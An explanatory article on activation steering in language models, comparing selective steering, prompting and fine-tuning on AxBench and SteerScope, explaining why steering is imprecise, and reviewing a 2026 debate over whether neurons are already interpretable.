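The simplest way to limit side effects is to steer less of the text. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares steering throughout the text with steering only at the beginning, sometimes at a single token. Across four models and five tasks, steering only at the beginning often preserved more of the model's general ability for a similar amount of control.

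Selective steering instead decides token by token. One of the methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* measures how far an activation lies along the steering direction, $\rho = h \cdot \hat{v}$, where $\hat{v}$ has length 1. If this is below a threshold $m$, the method reflects the activation to the other side:

$$h' = h + 2(m - \rho)\,\hat{v} \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

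Reflection takes a state that falls below a threshold along the chosen direction and moves it the same distance above the threshold. With the direction (1, 0) and a threshold of 2, the state (1, 2) moves to (3, 2), (1.9, 2) moves to (2.1, 2), and (2.5, 2) stays where it is. A constant push lowered scores on all three of the paper's ability tests, even at its best setting. Reflection preserved ability best, and it still raised Llama-3.3-70B's score on a standard honesty test from 53.6 to 75.5 per cent.

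The other selective method moves every activation below the threshold to the same target value. It scored higher on honesty, at 81.2 per cent, but reduced the Llama model's ability. Activations for neutral text, such as exam questions, fell near or below the threshold for honesty, so the method also steered the model on text unrelated to lying. Reflection made smaller changes to activations near the threshold, which probably explains why it reduced ability less.

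Xenos and colleagues try to remove the unwanted part of the vector before anyone uses it. They collect examples of several concepts and start from the difference between the average activation for the desired concept and the average for all of them. For any direction $w$ of length 1, they then calculate

$$w^{\top} S_{t}\, w - r\, w^{\top} \bar{S}\, w$$

The first term measures how widely the activations for the desired concept spread along $w$ from the common centre. The second measures the average spread for the other concepts, weighted by $r$. The method keeps only the part of the vector that lies along the highest-scoring directions. If many of the shop's other examples varied in formality, formality would get a low score, and the caution vector (2, 1) might become (2, 0).

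To test this, they skewed the training examples for ten concepts so that about 90 per cent came from one topic. On the AxBench scale from 0 to 2, the unfiltered vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while the filtered vector still scored 0.543. In the main comparison, which didn't use the skewed examples, the filtered vectors scored 75 to 151 per cent higher on AxBench than difference of means, across three models. AxBench scores depend on fluency as well as control. In a separate check, 23 human raters ranked the steering methods in the same order as the automatic judge.

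Examples of five to ten other concepts were enough to get most of the benefit. But the filter can remove formality as a distraction only if some of those examples are formal and others aren't. If the shop's cautious replies were the only formal ones, the method would leave formality in, and the engineer would still have to notice the problem herself.

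## Does steering control a model better than prompting or fine-tuning?

The engineer could avoid most of this work by adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ask for a receipt before approving a refund. She could also fine-tune the model on refund conversations that staff handled well. Steering is worth the extra work only if it does something these methods can't, or does the same thing better. Two benchmarks compare all three on the same models. On AxBench, from January 2025, prompting scored well ahead, though several newer steering methods have since passed it. SteerScope, from October 2026, measured many more side effects, and every steering method it tested that had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage.

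### How AxBench scores a reply

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. Some concepts are subjects, such as terms related to apple trees, and others are rules, such as including a telephone number in the reply. Each concept has 72 training replies that contain it and 72 that don't. The test instructions are ordinary requests that usually have nothing to do with the concept, so the model may have to explain how to sort a list while mentioning apple trees.

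GPT-4o-mini gives each reply three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. The first, $c$, is for how clearly the reply expresses the concept, the second, $r$, is for relevance to the instruction, and the third, $f$, is for fluency. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, slightly less than their ordinary average of 1.67. A single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, so a fluent, relevant reply that never mentions apple trees scores 0, as does a reply that only repeats "apple". But averaging scores over many replies can hide large differences in reliability. A method averages 1 if every reply scores 1, but also if half its replies score 2 and the other half score 0.

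The table shows the results for the concepts from layer 20 of each model.

| Method | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.151 | 0.191 |

For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the program put it before the request. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively few computing resources. It trains small tables of numbers to add to the weights. LoReFT trains a change to the activations that is more complex than adding a single direction, and researchers often group it with fine-tuning.

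Prompting performed best on both models. Fine-tuning nearly matched it on the smaller one but fell far behind on the larger one, probably because a larger model is better at following instructions. However, fine-tuning had only 72 examples per concept, which is very few. A shop with thousands of well-handled conversations to train on might get much better results from fine-tuning than those in this table.

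The autoencoder features had a different handicap, because each concept is a description that a language model wrote for a feature. A feature with a wrong description scores low however well it steers, whereas the trained methods learn from replies written to fit the description. With Arad and colleagues' selection method, autoencoder features beat the other activation methods at layer 31 of the larger model and reached 90.7 per cent of the best one's score at layer 20. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, and uses the concept rating alone to check whether a feature's label is accurate. Still, the better of Arad and colleagues' two averages, 0.546, is only about half of prompting's score on the same model.

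AxBench's choice of concepts also limits how well its results apply to the shop. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that autoencoder concepts are often very fine-grained, and that the test instructions weren't designed to bring out particular concepts. The shop needs a model that shows caution about refunds in conversations about refunds, which is rather different from one that can mention apple trees in an answer about sorting.

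### Which methods have passed prompting?

Three later methods score higher than prompting on both models, at least for concepts they were trained on. The table also gives results for new concepts, where a method is given only a written description. A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's gated method that steers at every layer, has no results for new concepts because it needs training for each one. FLAS, from *Beyond Steering Vector*, moves each activation in three small steps and recalculates the direction at each step.

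| Method | Gemma 2B, trained concepts | Gemma 2B, new concepts | Gemma 9B, trained concepts | Gemma 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | none | 1.120 | none |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

HyperSteer's lead over prompting is tiny and disappears on new concepts. FLAS has a large lead on the smaller model, but on new concepts for the larger model it leads by only 0.022. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its score of 1.015 is about 0.09 wide, so that lead could easily be due to chance. FLAS also needs far more preparation than a prompt. It was trained on about 16,000 concepts, and in tests with smaller training sets it overtook prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts.

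Some methods have outscored prompting, but only on the smaller model. LoReFT trained with RePS, Wu and colleagues' method that uses pairs of responses, scored 0.805 on that model but 0.757 on the larger one.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better reply to the customer's question. Heyman and Vandeputte found that A-PSR's lead came from expressing the concept more strongly. On the smaller model, its answers were noticeably less relevant than those from prompting.

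### What SteerScope adds

The relevance rating is also more lenient than it sounds. The judge's instructions are to check only whether a reply is on the same topic as the request, and to disregard how informative it is. If a customer asked when an order would arrive, a reply with the wrong date could still get full marks.

SteerScope, from Yang and colleagues, keeps the three AxBench ratings and adds 12 other measures. It covers 23 methods on the same two Gemma models: 19 that act on activations, two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. Eleven of its 15 measures record side effects:

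- relevance and fluency
- general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and the ability to follow exact instructions
- truthfulness on questions that invite common misconceptions
- two measures of social bias
- how often the model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

The other four measure how strongly the model expresses the concept, how well that effect carries over to other languages, and how much the effect depends on the number and choice of training examples.

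To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its scale and take the average:

$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_{j} - x_{j}'}{s_{j}}$$

Here $x_{j}$ is the score on measure $j$ before steering, $x_{j}'$ is the score afterwards, and $s_{j}$ is the measure's range, which is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for everything else. For measures where a low score is better, such as bias, the two scores swap places. Because $D$ is an average, an improvement on one measure can cancel a loss on another, and a serious loss on a single measure has only a small effect. If accuracy in mathematics fell by 33 percentage points and nothing else changed, $D$ would be only 0.03.

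Every activation method that produced stronger concept expression than the prompting baseline also had greater combined side effects. A-PSR was one of these methods. At its best overall strength, it raised concept expression, scored from 0 to 2, by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one. Its combined side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, which means the 11 measures worsened by an average of 11 or 12 per cent of their ranges.

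A smaller comparison, with 50 concepts and requests in English, shows how one method can score higher than another on AxBench but lower on SteerScope. On the 2B model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.31 points, while prompting raised it by 0.96. A-PSR also reduced relevance by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting. Its AxBench score still rose more, by 0.95 against 0.84, because the extra concept expression outweighed the lost relevance.

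The trained steering methods generally did less damage than the untrained ones, but like fine-tuning, they need enough examples. With only 24 labelled examples per concept, LoRA raised the AxBench score by 0.39 on the smaller model and 0.09 on the larger one, while A-PSR raised it by 0.63 and 0.91. Prompting, which needs no examples, raised it by 0.79 and 1.06.

### Steering in another language

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the methods still worked for requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. In each cell below, the first figure is for English and the second is the average for the other four languages. Every change is relative to the unsteered model in the same language. The last column gives the share of the English gain in the AxBench score that remained in the other languages.

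| Model and method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 46% |
| Gemma 9B, prompting | 1.08 → 1.08 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.03 | 95% |
| Gemma 9B, difference of means | 0.46 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.67 | 0.14 → 0.20 | 88% |

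On the smaller model, difference of means had about a third of prompting's effect in English and reduced relevance and fluency more. Its effect was just as strong in the other languages, but the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled. A shop that tested its caution vector in English might therefore see that its Spanish replies were equally cautious but miss that they no longer answered the question.

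The 88 per cent for the larger model is much higher, but it is a share of a small gain. Difference of means had improved the English score by only 0.35, compared with 1.03 for prompting.

### When weak steering helps

At low strength, some methods improved scores they weren't meant to affect. Yang and colleagues checked this for general knowledge on the smaller model by reversing the steering directions, and the gains disappeared or turned into losses. If any slight disturbance had been enough to help, the reversed directions should have helped too. More likely, the steered concept and the tested ability overlap inside the model. The engineer's caution vector might also improve other scores, but she would have to measure the effect, because the overlap could just as easily make the model worse.

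### How far does the result extend?

Both benchmarks use the same two models, which date from 2024 and are small by current standards. It isn't clear which approach gains more from a larger model. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* found that prompting stopped improving on the 9B model, while trained vectors kept improving with scale. But when Wu and colleagues tested RePS on Gemma models with up to 27 billion weights, RePS narrowed the gap with prompting but didn't close it.

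Yang and colleagues applied all the single-layer methods at layer 20, which is about 77 per cent of the way through the smaller model but only 48 per cent of the way through the larger one. Some methods might do better at other layers. In tests on the smaller model, FLAS scored 1.044 at layer 10, 0.946 at layer 15 and 1.015 at layer 20. The choice of layer can't explain A-PSR's side effects, however, because A-PSR acts at every layer. SteerScope may also be unfair to FLAS because Yang and colleagues trained FLAS on 500 concepts instead of 16,000.

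The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another source of uncertainty. In a check for AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered replies. The correlation between the judge's ratings and theirs was 0.58, and the correlation among the people themselves was 0.57. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but people didn't agree very closely on what counts as a fluent reply or a clearly expressed concept. Most of the other side-effect measures don't depend on this judge. They come from tests with fixed answers or rules, except for the safety tests, which a second language model judges.

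A shop probably cares more about fluent, relevant replies than about mathematics, so equal weights may not suit it. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. When all combinations were equally likely, in over 99.8 per cent of cases no method at any strength beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few measures, the figure was 88.6 per cent for the smaller model and 92.1 per cent for the larger one. An owner with very specific priorities might find a steering method that suits her better, but the general result doesn't depend on weighting everything equally. The comparison also gave steering an advantage, because many of the methods were tried at 14 strengths against a single prompt.

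### What steering can do that a prompt can't

An engineer can prompt a model for slightly or extremely cautious replies, but a prompt has no number to raise by a tenth. Heyman and Vandeputte tested personality traits in three models, adjusting the steering method A-PSR to match the coherence of prompting. All three models expressed the traits more strongly with A-PSR than with prompting. The difference was small for Llama 3B (92.5 against 91.5 out of 100) and Llama 8B (96.4 against 95.7), but substantial for Qwen 7B (83.9 against 71.6).

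The adjustment is more useful with some methods than others. On the larger Gemma model, difference of means and ReFT-r1 broke down at high strengths, while FLAS expressed the concept more and more strongly with little loss of relevance or fluency. Prompting can also have a strong effect. On the same model, Yang and colleagues' second kind of prompt, which ordered the model to include the concept even where it made no sense, raised concept expression by 1.45 points. That was slightly more than A-PSR's 1.41, but the prompt reduced relevance much more.

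A vector also takes up no space in the prompt. If the shop's instructions were 300 tokens long, a million requests would include 300 million tokens of instructions. Steering saves less computation than this suggests, because an inference engine can process shared instructions once and reuse the result, and steering itself adds computation at run time. The advantage over fine-tuning is that vectors are easier to switch. Engineers can merge a LoRA change into the weights so that it adds no computation at run time, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is impractical when one model serves many purposes, and that swapping the changes during use takes extra computation. A hook can add a different vector for each request.

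The case for steering is strongest when customers try to defeat the owner's instructions. Suppose the owner tells the model never to discuss a rival's products. A customer's message can get the model to ignore this rule, because the rule and the message are both text in the same prompt. A hook keeps removing the direction whatever the customer writes. Wu and colleagues found that models trained with RePS to suppress a concept withstood prompt-based attacks that defeated written instructions. This protection may not extend to the model's other safeguards, which steering can weaken.

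Steering can also reinforce an instruction that the model often fails to follow. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this with 12 kinds of formatting instruction, such as dividing a reply into sections. The table shows the percentage of replies that complied, using the single-layer version of their method.

| Model | Prompting | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 62.8 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 66.8 | 54.9 | 83.2 |
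| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 62.7 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 9B | 85.7 | 66.1 | 93.1 |

Combining steering with prompting worked best in every model, although coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100 compared with prompting alone. Steering alone did worse than prompting in three of the four models, partly because five of the 12 kinds of instruction include a detail such as the number of sections. One vector can push the model towards using sections, but it can't specify how many the user wants.

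### Choosing a method for the job

The shop should begin with a prompt, because its return policy contains details that a single vector can't express, such as which purchases need a receipt and how many days a customer has to return them. A prompt works with closed models, needs no training examples, and can be changed by the owner in a minute. Prompting also worked well in other languages. The billing program should still enforce any limit that must never be exceeded.

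Steering is worth trying if the shop runs an open-weight model and the prompt has a specific weakness. For example, if the model follows the policy but believes customers too readily, the engineer could keep the prompt, add a trained caution vector and adjust its strength. She might also want to vary the caution between groups of customers, or to keep the model off a subject that people deliberately try to raise. Difference of means is quick to try with only a few examples, but it did too poorly in both benchmarks to be a good choice for live conversations.

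Fine-tuning suits lasting changes that should apply to every conversation, especially if the shop has thousands of good examples. It can teach the model how the shop handles a complicated return. It takes more computing and preparation, and Heyman and Vandeputte cite evidence that it can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The engineer should repeat her safety tests after fine-tuning, as she would after adding a vector.

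## Why is steering imprecise?

An engineer who lowers the refund limit knows that sales tax will stay the same, but she has no comparable reason to expect that a caution vector won't change delivery dates. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may apply to the same model. Concepts may overlap inside the network, the engineer may have built a poor vector, or later layers may turn a simple change into a complicated one. These problems need different remedies, and some may not have one.

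### Concepts that overlap

Suppose that caution and formality each have a direction of length 1, $v_{c}$ and $v_{f}$, and that the cosine similarity between them is 0.6. The owner wants somewhat more of both, so the engineer adds each vector at strength 1. The total push along the caution direction is

$$(v_{c} + v_{f}) \cdot v_{c} = 1 + 0.6 = 1.6$$

The push along formality is also 1.6, so each concept moves 60 per cent further than she intended. If she adds only the caution vector, formality still rises by 0.6.

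With two concepts, the engineer can correct for this overlap, or entanglement. Adding caution at a strength of 1.5625 and formality at −0.9375 raises caution by exactly 1 and leaves formality unchanged. But this correction can fail once the model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers. For example, the directions for caution, formality and friendliness might lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. To raise caution alone, she would need a direction at right angles to both formality and friendliness, and the plane doesn't contain one.

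*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that if a network has to represent more features than it has neurons, it must compress them into a space with too few dimensions to give each feature its own. Researchers call this superposition. They can't check whether a network has more features than neurons simply by counting the features, because sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds divide the same activations differently.

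Superposition can make steering imprecise even if any two concepts overlap only slightly. Two random directions in gpt-oss-120b's residual stream, which has 2,880 dimensions, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. If the model held a million concepts in random directions, a push of length 1 along one of them would typically move each of the others by about 0.02. The squares of these small movements would add up to about 347, compared with 1 for the intended movement. How much harm they do depends on the later layers, because a neuron that responds only above some threshold won't react to most of them.

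Concepts can also overlap because they occur together in the training text. When Anthropic steered Claude with an anti-abortion feature, Claude also gave more anti-immigration answers. The likelier reason is that the same people often write both opinions, not that the network lacked the space to represent them separately. A larger network would have more space to separate unrelated concepts, but it would still learn which opinions tend to go together.

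Overlapping directions don't fully explain the imprecision, however. In experiments by Ong and colleagues, the similarity between two vectors poorly predicted their side effects, which often depended on which of the two behaviours was steered. The model's computation after the addition must therefore process the two vectors differently.

### One vector for many differences

A steering vector is usually an average, which can describe the examples behind it poorly. Suppose that in half of the shop's example pairs, the cautious reply asks for a receipt, and in the other half it passes the case to a manager. If the first number in the activation now stands for receipts and the second for managers, the differences might be (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average to (1, 1). This vector pushes the model towards both actions with every customer, even when only one makes sense.

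In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looked for signs of this problem in 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Earlier tests with the same model, Llama 2 7B Chat, had shown that contrastive activation addition worked well on some of these sets and badly on others. Braun measured the cosine similarity between the activation difference in each pair and the final vector. This similarity would be 1 if all the pairs differed in the same way, and it is 0.71 for every pair in the shop example. Steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher similarity.

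How well the two groups of examples separate along the vector also predicted reliability. A standard measure of separation divides the distance between the group averages by the typical spread within a group:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{+}^{2} + \sigma_{-}^{2})/2}}$$

In the original two-dimensional example, the average cautious reply had a dot product of 7 with the steering vector, and the average incautious reply had a dot product of 2. If the spread in each group is 1, $d'$ is 5 and the groups hardly overlap. If the spread is 10, $d'$ is 0.5, and many incautious replies lie further along the vector than many cautious ones. The vector is (2, 1) either way, because subtracting the averages discards the spread. An engineer can easily compute both measures from her examples to check for likely imprecision before she steers anything.

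Braun concludes that the method fails when a single straight direction is too simple for how the model represents the behaviour. That may be true for some behaviours, but a badly estimated direction could produce the same failures. Davarmanesh and colleagues still added a fixed vector at each layer, but they nearly doubled the share of concepts they could steer by estimating the vectors better. Braun also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, which is hard to reconcile with one correct direction per behaviour.

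The predictors are also only correlated with how well steering works. If a model barely represents a behaviour, that may cause both the inconsistent examples and the failed steering. Collecting more consistent examples wouldn't help much in that case.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

Some concepts have a shape that a single direction can't follow. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects evidence that days of the week and months form loops in activation space, while years lie along smooth curves.

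If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Thursday is at about (−0.90, 0.43), and the vector from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). Steering from Monday with half of this vector leads to (0.05, 0.22), near the centre of the circle and far from every day. An engineer who expected to land between Tuesday and Wednesday would have to move along the circle instead.

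The same vector also fails when added to another day. Adding it to Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle. The nearest day is Thursday, but three days after Tuesday is Friday. Rotating the activation by 154 degrees would move every day forward by three, but adding a fixed vector cannot.

If many concepts are curved in this way, methods that adapt the change to the current activation should work better than fixed vectors. Several do, including FLAS and the version of HyperSteer that reads the main model's activations.

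Curvature may not be the reason for these gains, though, because an adaptive method also learns *how much* to push at each token. Heyman and Vandeputte got a clear improvement at a single layer by learning only the strength and keeping the direction fixed. A fairer test would give two methods the same training and the same control over strength, but let only one vary the direction.

The forum post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* tries to reproduce Goodfire's work on steering along curved surfaces. It treats curves as a generalisation of the straight-line view, which it says has been highly successful. Two straight directions are enough to describe the circle of days, and a pair of probes could read the day from them. The best-known curves also come from things with a natural order or arrangement, such as dates and colours, and caution about refunds may have no comparable shape.

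### States that no prompt produces

Steering can put a model into a state that it would never reach by reading text. A counting argument proves this. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so you could in principle number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let $S$ be the set of activations that these prompts produce at the layer and token where the engineer steers. Each prompt produces one activation, so you could number the members of $S$ too.

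Now take the strengths at which steering turns one prompted activation into another:

$$A = \{\alpha : h + \alpha v = h' \text{ for some } h, h' \in S\}$$

If $v$ isn't zero, at most one strength moves $h$ to $h'$ for any given pair. The pairs can be put in a numbered list, so the strengths in $A$ can too. The numbers in such a list make up 0% of any continuous range, so if the engineer picks her strength at random from one, the chance that it belongs to $A$ is zero. Almost every strength therefore sends every prompt to a state that no prompt produces.

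The argument doesn't depend on how the network works inside, but it assumes exact real numbers, and computers round them. If each of the 2,880 numbers takes 16 bits, there are about $10^{13{,}871}$ possible activations. With a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, there are only about $10^{5{,}303}$ prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, so they can produce only a minute fraction of those activations. Beyond about 2,600 tokens, there are more prompts than activations, and counting alone no longer proves that some activations can't be produced by any prompt.

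A more serious objection is that the theorem doesn't measure how far steered states are from the states prompts can produce. A steered state could lie a millionth of a unit from a prompted one, and the later layers would then produce nearly the same output for both. Adding a tiny amount of random noise also creates an unreachable state, and nobody would expect that to harm the model. So the theorem can't by itself explain why steered text deteriorates. It still means that however many prompts an engineer tests, they won't cover the steered states, so they can't rule out a fault in the steered model that way.

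The damage seems to depend on how far steering moves the activations. In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment, steering with any of the 29 features began to reduce accuracy sharply outside roughly the same range of strengths, although the features' labels had little in common beyond bias and politics. That would make sense if distance from ordinary activations mattered more than the concept. But large pushes along a curve or overlapping directions could cause similar damage, so this result doesn't show which one is the cause.

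### What later layers do with the change

Even a vector that represents only caution can change formality, because many models rescale the residual stream before each layer's calculations. The table shows what the next layer would receive if the engineer added different amounts of (1, 0) to the earlier state (1, 2), with caution first and formality second, and the model then divided the result by its length.

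| Strength | Steered state | State after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (0.45, 0.89) |
| 1 | (2, 2) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (0.83, 0.55) |
| 4 | (5, 2) | (0.93, 0.37) |
| 9 | (10, 2) | (0.98, 0.20) |

The first unit of strength raises caution by 0.26. Increasing the strength from 4 to 9 raises caution by only 0.05, while formality drops from 0.37 to 0.20. An engineer who sees little improvement and keeps increasing the strength will mostly remove everything else the activation contains.

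Thresholds can also create effects that appear only when the engineer uses two vectors together. Suppose a later neuron adds the caution and formality numbers, subtracts 4.5 and fires only if the result is above zero. It does not fire in the state (1, 2), and raising either number by 1 is not enough to make it fire. If she raises both by 1, the sum is 5 and the neuron fires. Testing the vectors separately would not reveal what the neuron contributes, perhaps a tendency to quote legal terms.

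*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) demonstrates extreme cases of such effects in common language models. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer well towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated third task when added together.

These results contradict two assumptions that Chris Olah of Anthropic has used to describe the straight-line view of concepts. One is that a longer vector means more of the same concept, and the other is that adding two vectors combines their concepts. An engineer makes the same assumptions when she turns up a vector or uses two at once. But Hewitt searched for vectors that break these assumptions, so his results prove that such vectors exist without showing that a caution vector made from ordinary examples is likely to be one.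 He agrees that adding vectors often works well, but recommends careful testing because it isn't guaranteed to.

For small changes, adding the effects can be a reasonable approximation. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* estimates the effect of changing a neuron by multiplying the size of the change by the slope of the output at that point. This is good enough to find influential neurons, but it overpredicts the effect of larger changes. The post attributes this error to rescaling and interactions between later parts of the network. The forecasts by Ong and colleagues also rely on such an approximation, and the most confident ones could hardly have been right so often if the next few layers made every change unrecognizable.

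### Are the neurons already readable?

A dispute that began in October 2026 concerns whether concepts are as tangled as the superposition account suggests. Most of it is about neurons. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed direction by that number and adds the result back to the stream:

$$h' = h + a_{i}(h) \, d_{i}$$

This closely resembles the formula for steering, except that the strength depends on the input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector gated by its context. On this view, a network already contains hundreds of thousands of steering vectors, but engineers can't tell what they do.

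For years, researchers thought that adjusting a single neuron usually couldn't change one concept without affecting others. Their standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what are polysemantic neurons*, considers whether such a neuron might detect something cats and cars share, such as sleekness, and reports that experiments with generated images had ruled this out. The accepted explanation was superposition, and researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

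In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that he and others misread this evidence. He thinks the cat and car neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate it, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a 30 October revision to the essay clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

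He proposes "recursive generalisation" as an alternative to superposition. In this account, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern during training, then comes to detect related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. This suggests that a shortage of neurons had not forced unrelated concepts together, since the retrained model had no more neurons than the original. The result is better evidence than a new interpretation of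 a single neuron, but it comes from an image model, and Cammarata decided what counted as easy to interpret.

He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron *poles* in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related branches. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He calls the audit preliminary and says the figures depend on how many weak activations he includes and what he counts as one thing.

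His figure for the older GPT-2 XL is lower, at about 70 per cent of neurons. His figures can't be compared directly with the 1.7 per cent from 2023. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the 2023 project counted a neuron only if GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance in its activations, and that 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons passed. A neuron with one recognisable meaning could still fail that test because its weaker activations were hard to predict.

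Independent research also supports studying neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring the features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

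Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the selected groups raised the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, by only 2.9 per cent. Their written descriptions of neurons let another model tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text.

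That comparison is fairly easy, since a description such as "Colorado" immediately rules out most random passages. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. The simulated activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons mix unrelated meanings.

Neel Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look mixed to him. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how closely related the things that activate a neuron must be to count as one meaning. For example, Cammarata's own notes describe a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines. It is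 reasonable to say that this neuron has one main meaning, but also reasonable to count steam engines as a separate one.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions how far the evidence extends. It measured how many neurons 23 models must keep active on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the models grew faster than the share fell.

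According to the same post, Goodfire's figure leaves out a group of neurons that processes every token. Including that group, Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. This is still a small part of the network, but explaining one token of a large model's output could mean reading hundreds of thousands of neurons. Cammarata hopes that AI agents will do most of this reading.

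Even if he is right about every neuron, steering vectors could still overlap. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. At most 1,600 directions in that stream can be at right angles to one another, so most of the neurons' directions must overlap with others. Some of this overlap will be harmless, because many neurons have related effects. But engineers usually add their vectors to the residual stream, where directions can still be entangled even if each neuron is readable.

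### A readable neuron may be a bad place to intervene

The findings about neurons could help with steering. In tests on open-weight models, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, then used the neurons' output directions as steering vectors. These worked about as well as trained vectors and required no collected examples or training. For example, an engineer who wants to make a model more cautious might find a neuron that promotes asking for evidence and try its output direction as a steering vector.

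Knowing what a neuron does in one case doesn't reveal everything that depends on it, so it can be unclear whether an engineer should change it. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. This effect is easy to interpret and is arguably a single job. But an engineer who removed the neuron to make the model less useful to hackers could also damage its answers about the Bible.

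The opposite problem occurs when many neurons have the same function. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons tend to represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still follow how the model recalls it. Changing any one of them may have no effect, but changing all of them affects every other fact that uses those concepts. Copying the edit about the chief executive into more layers involved a similar trade-off.

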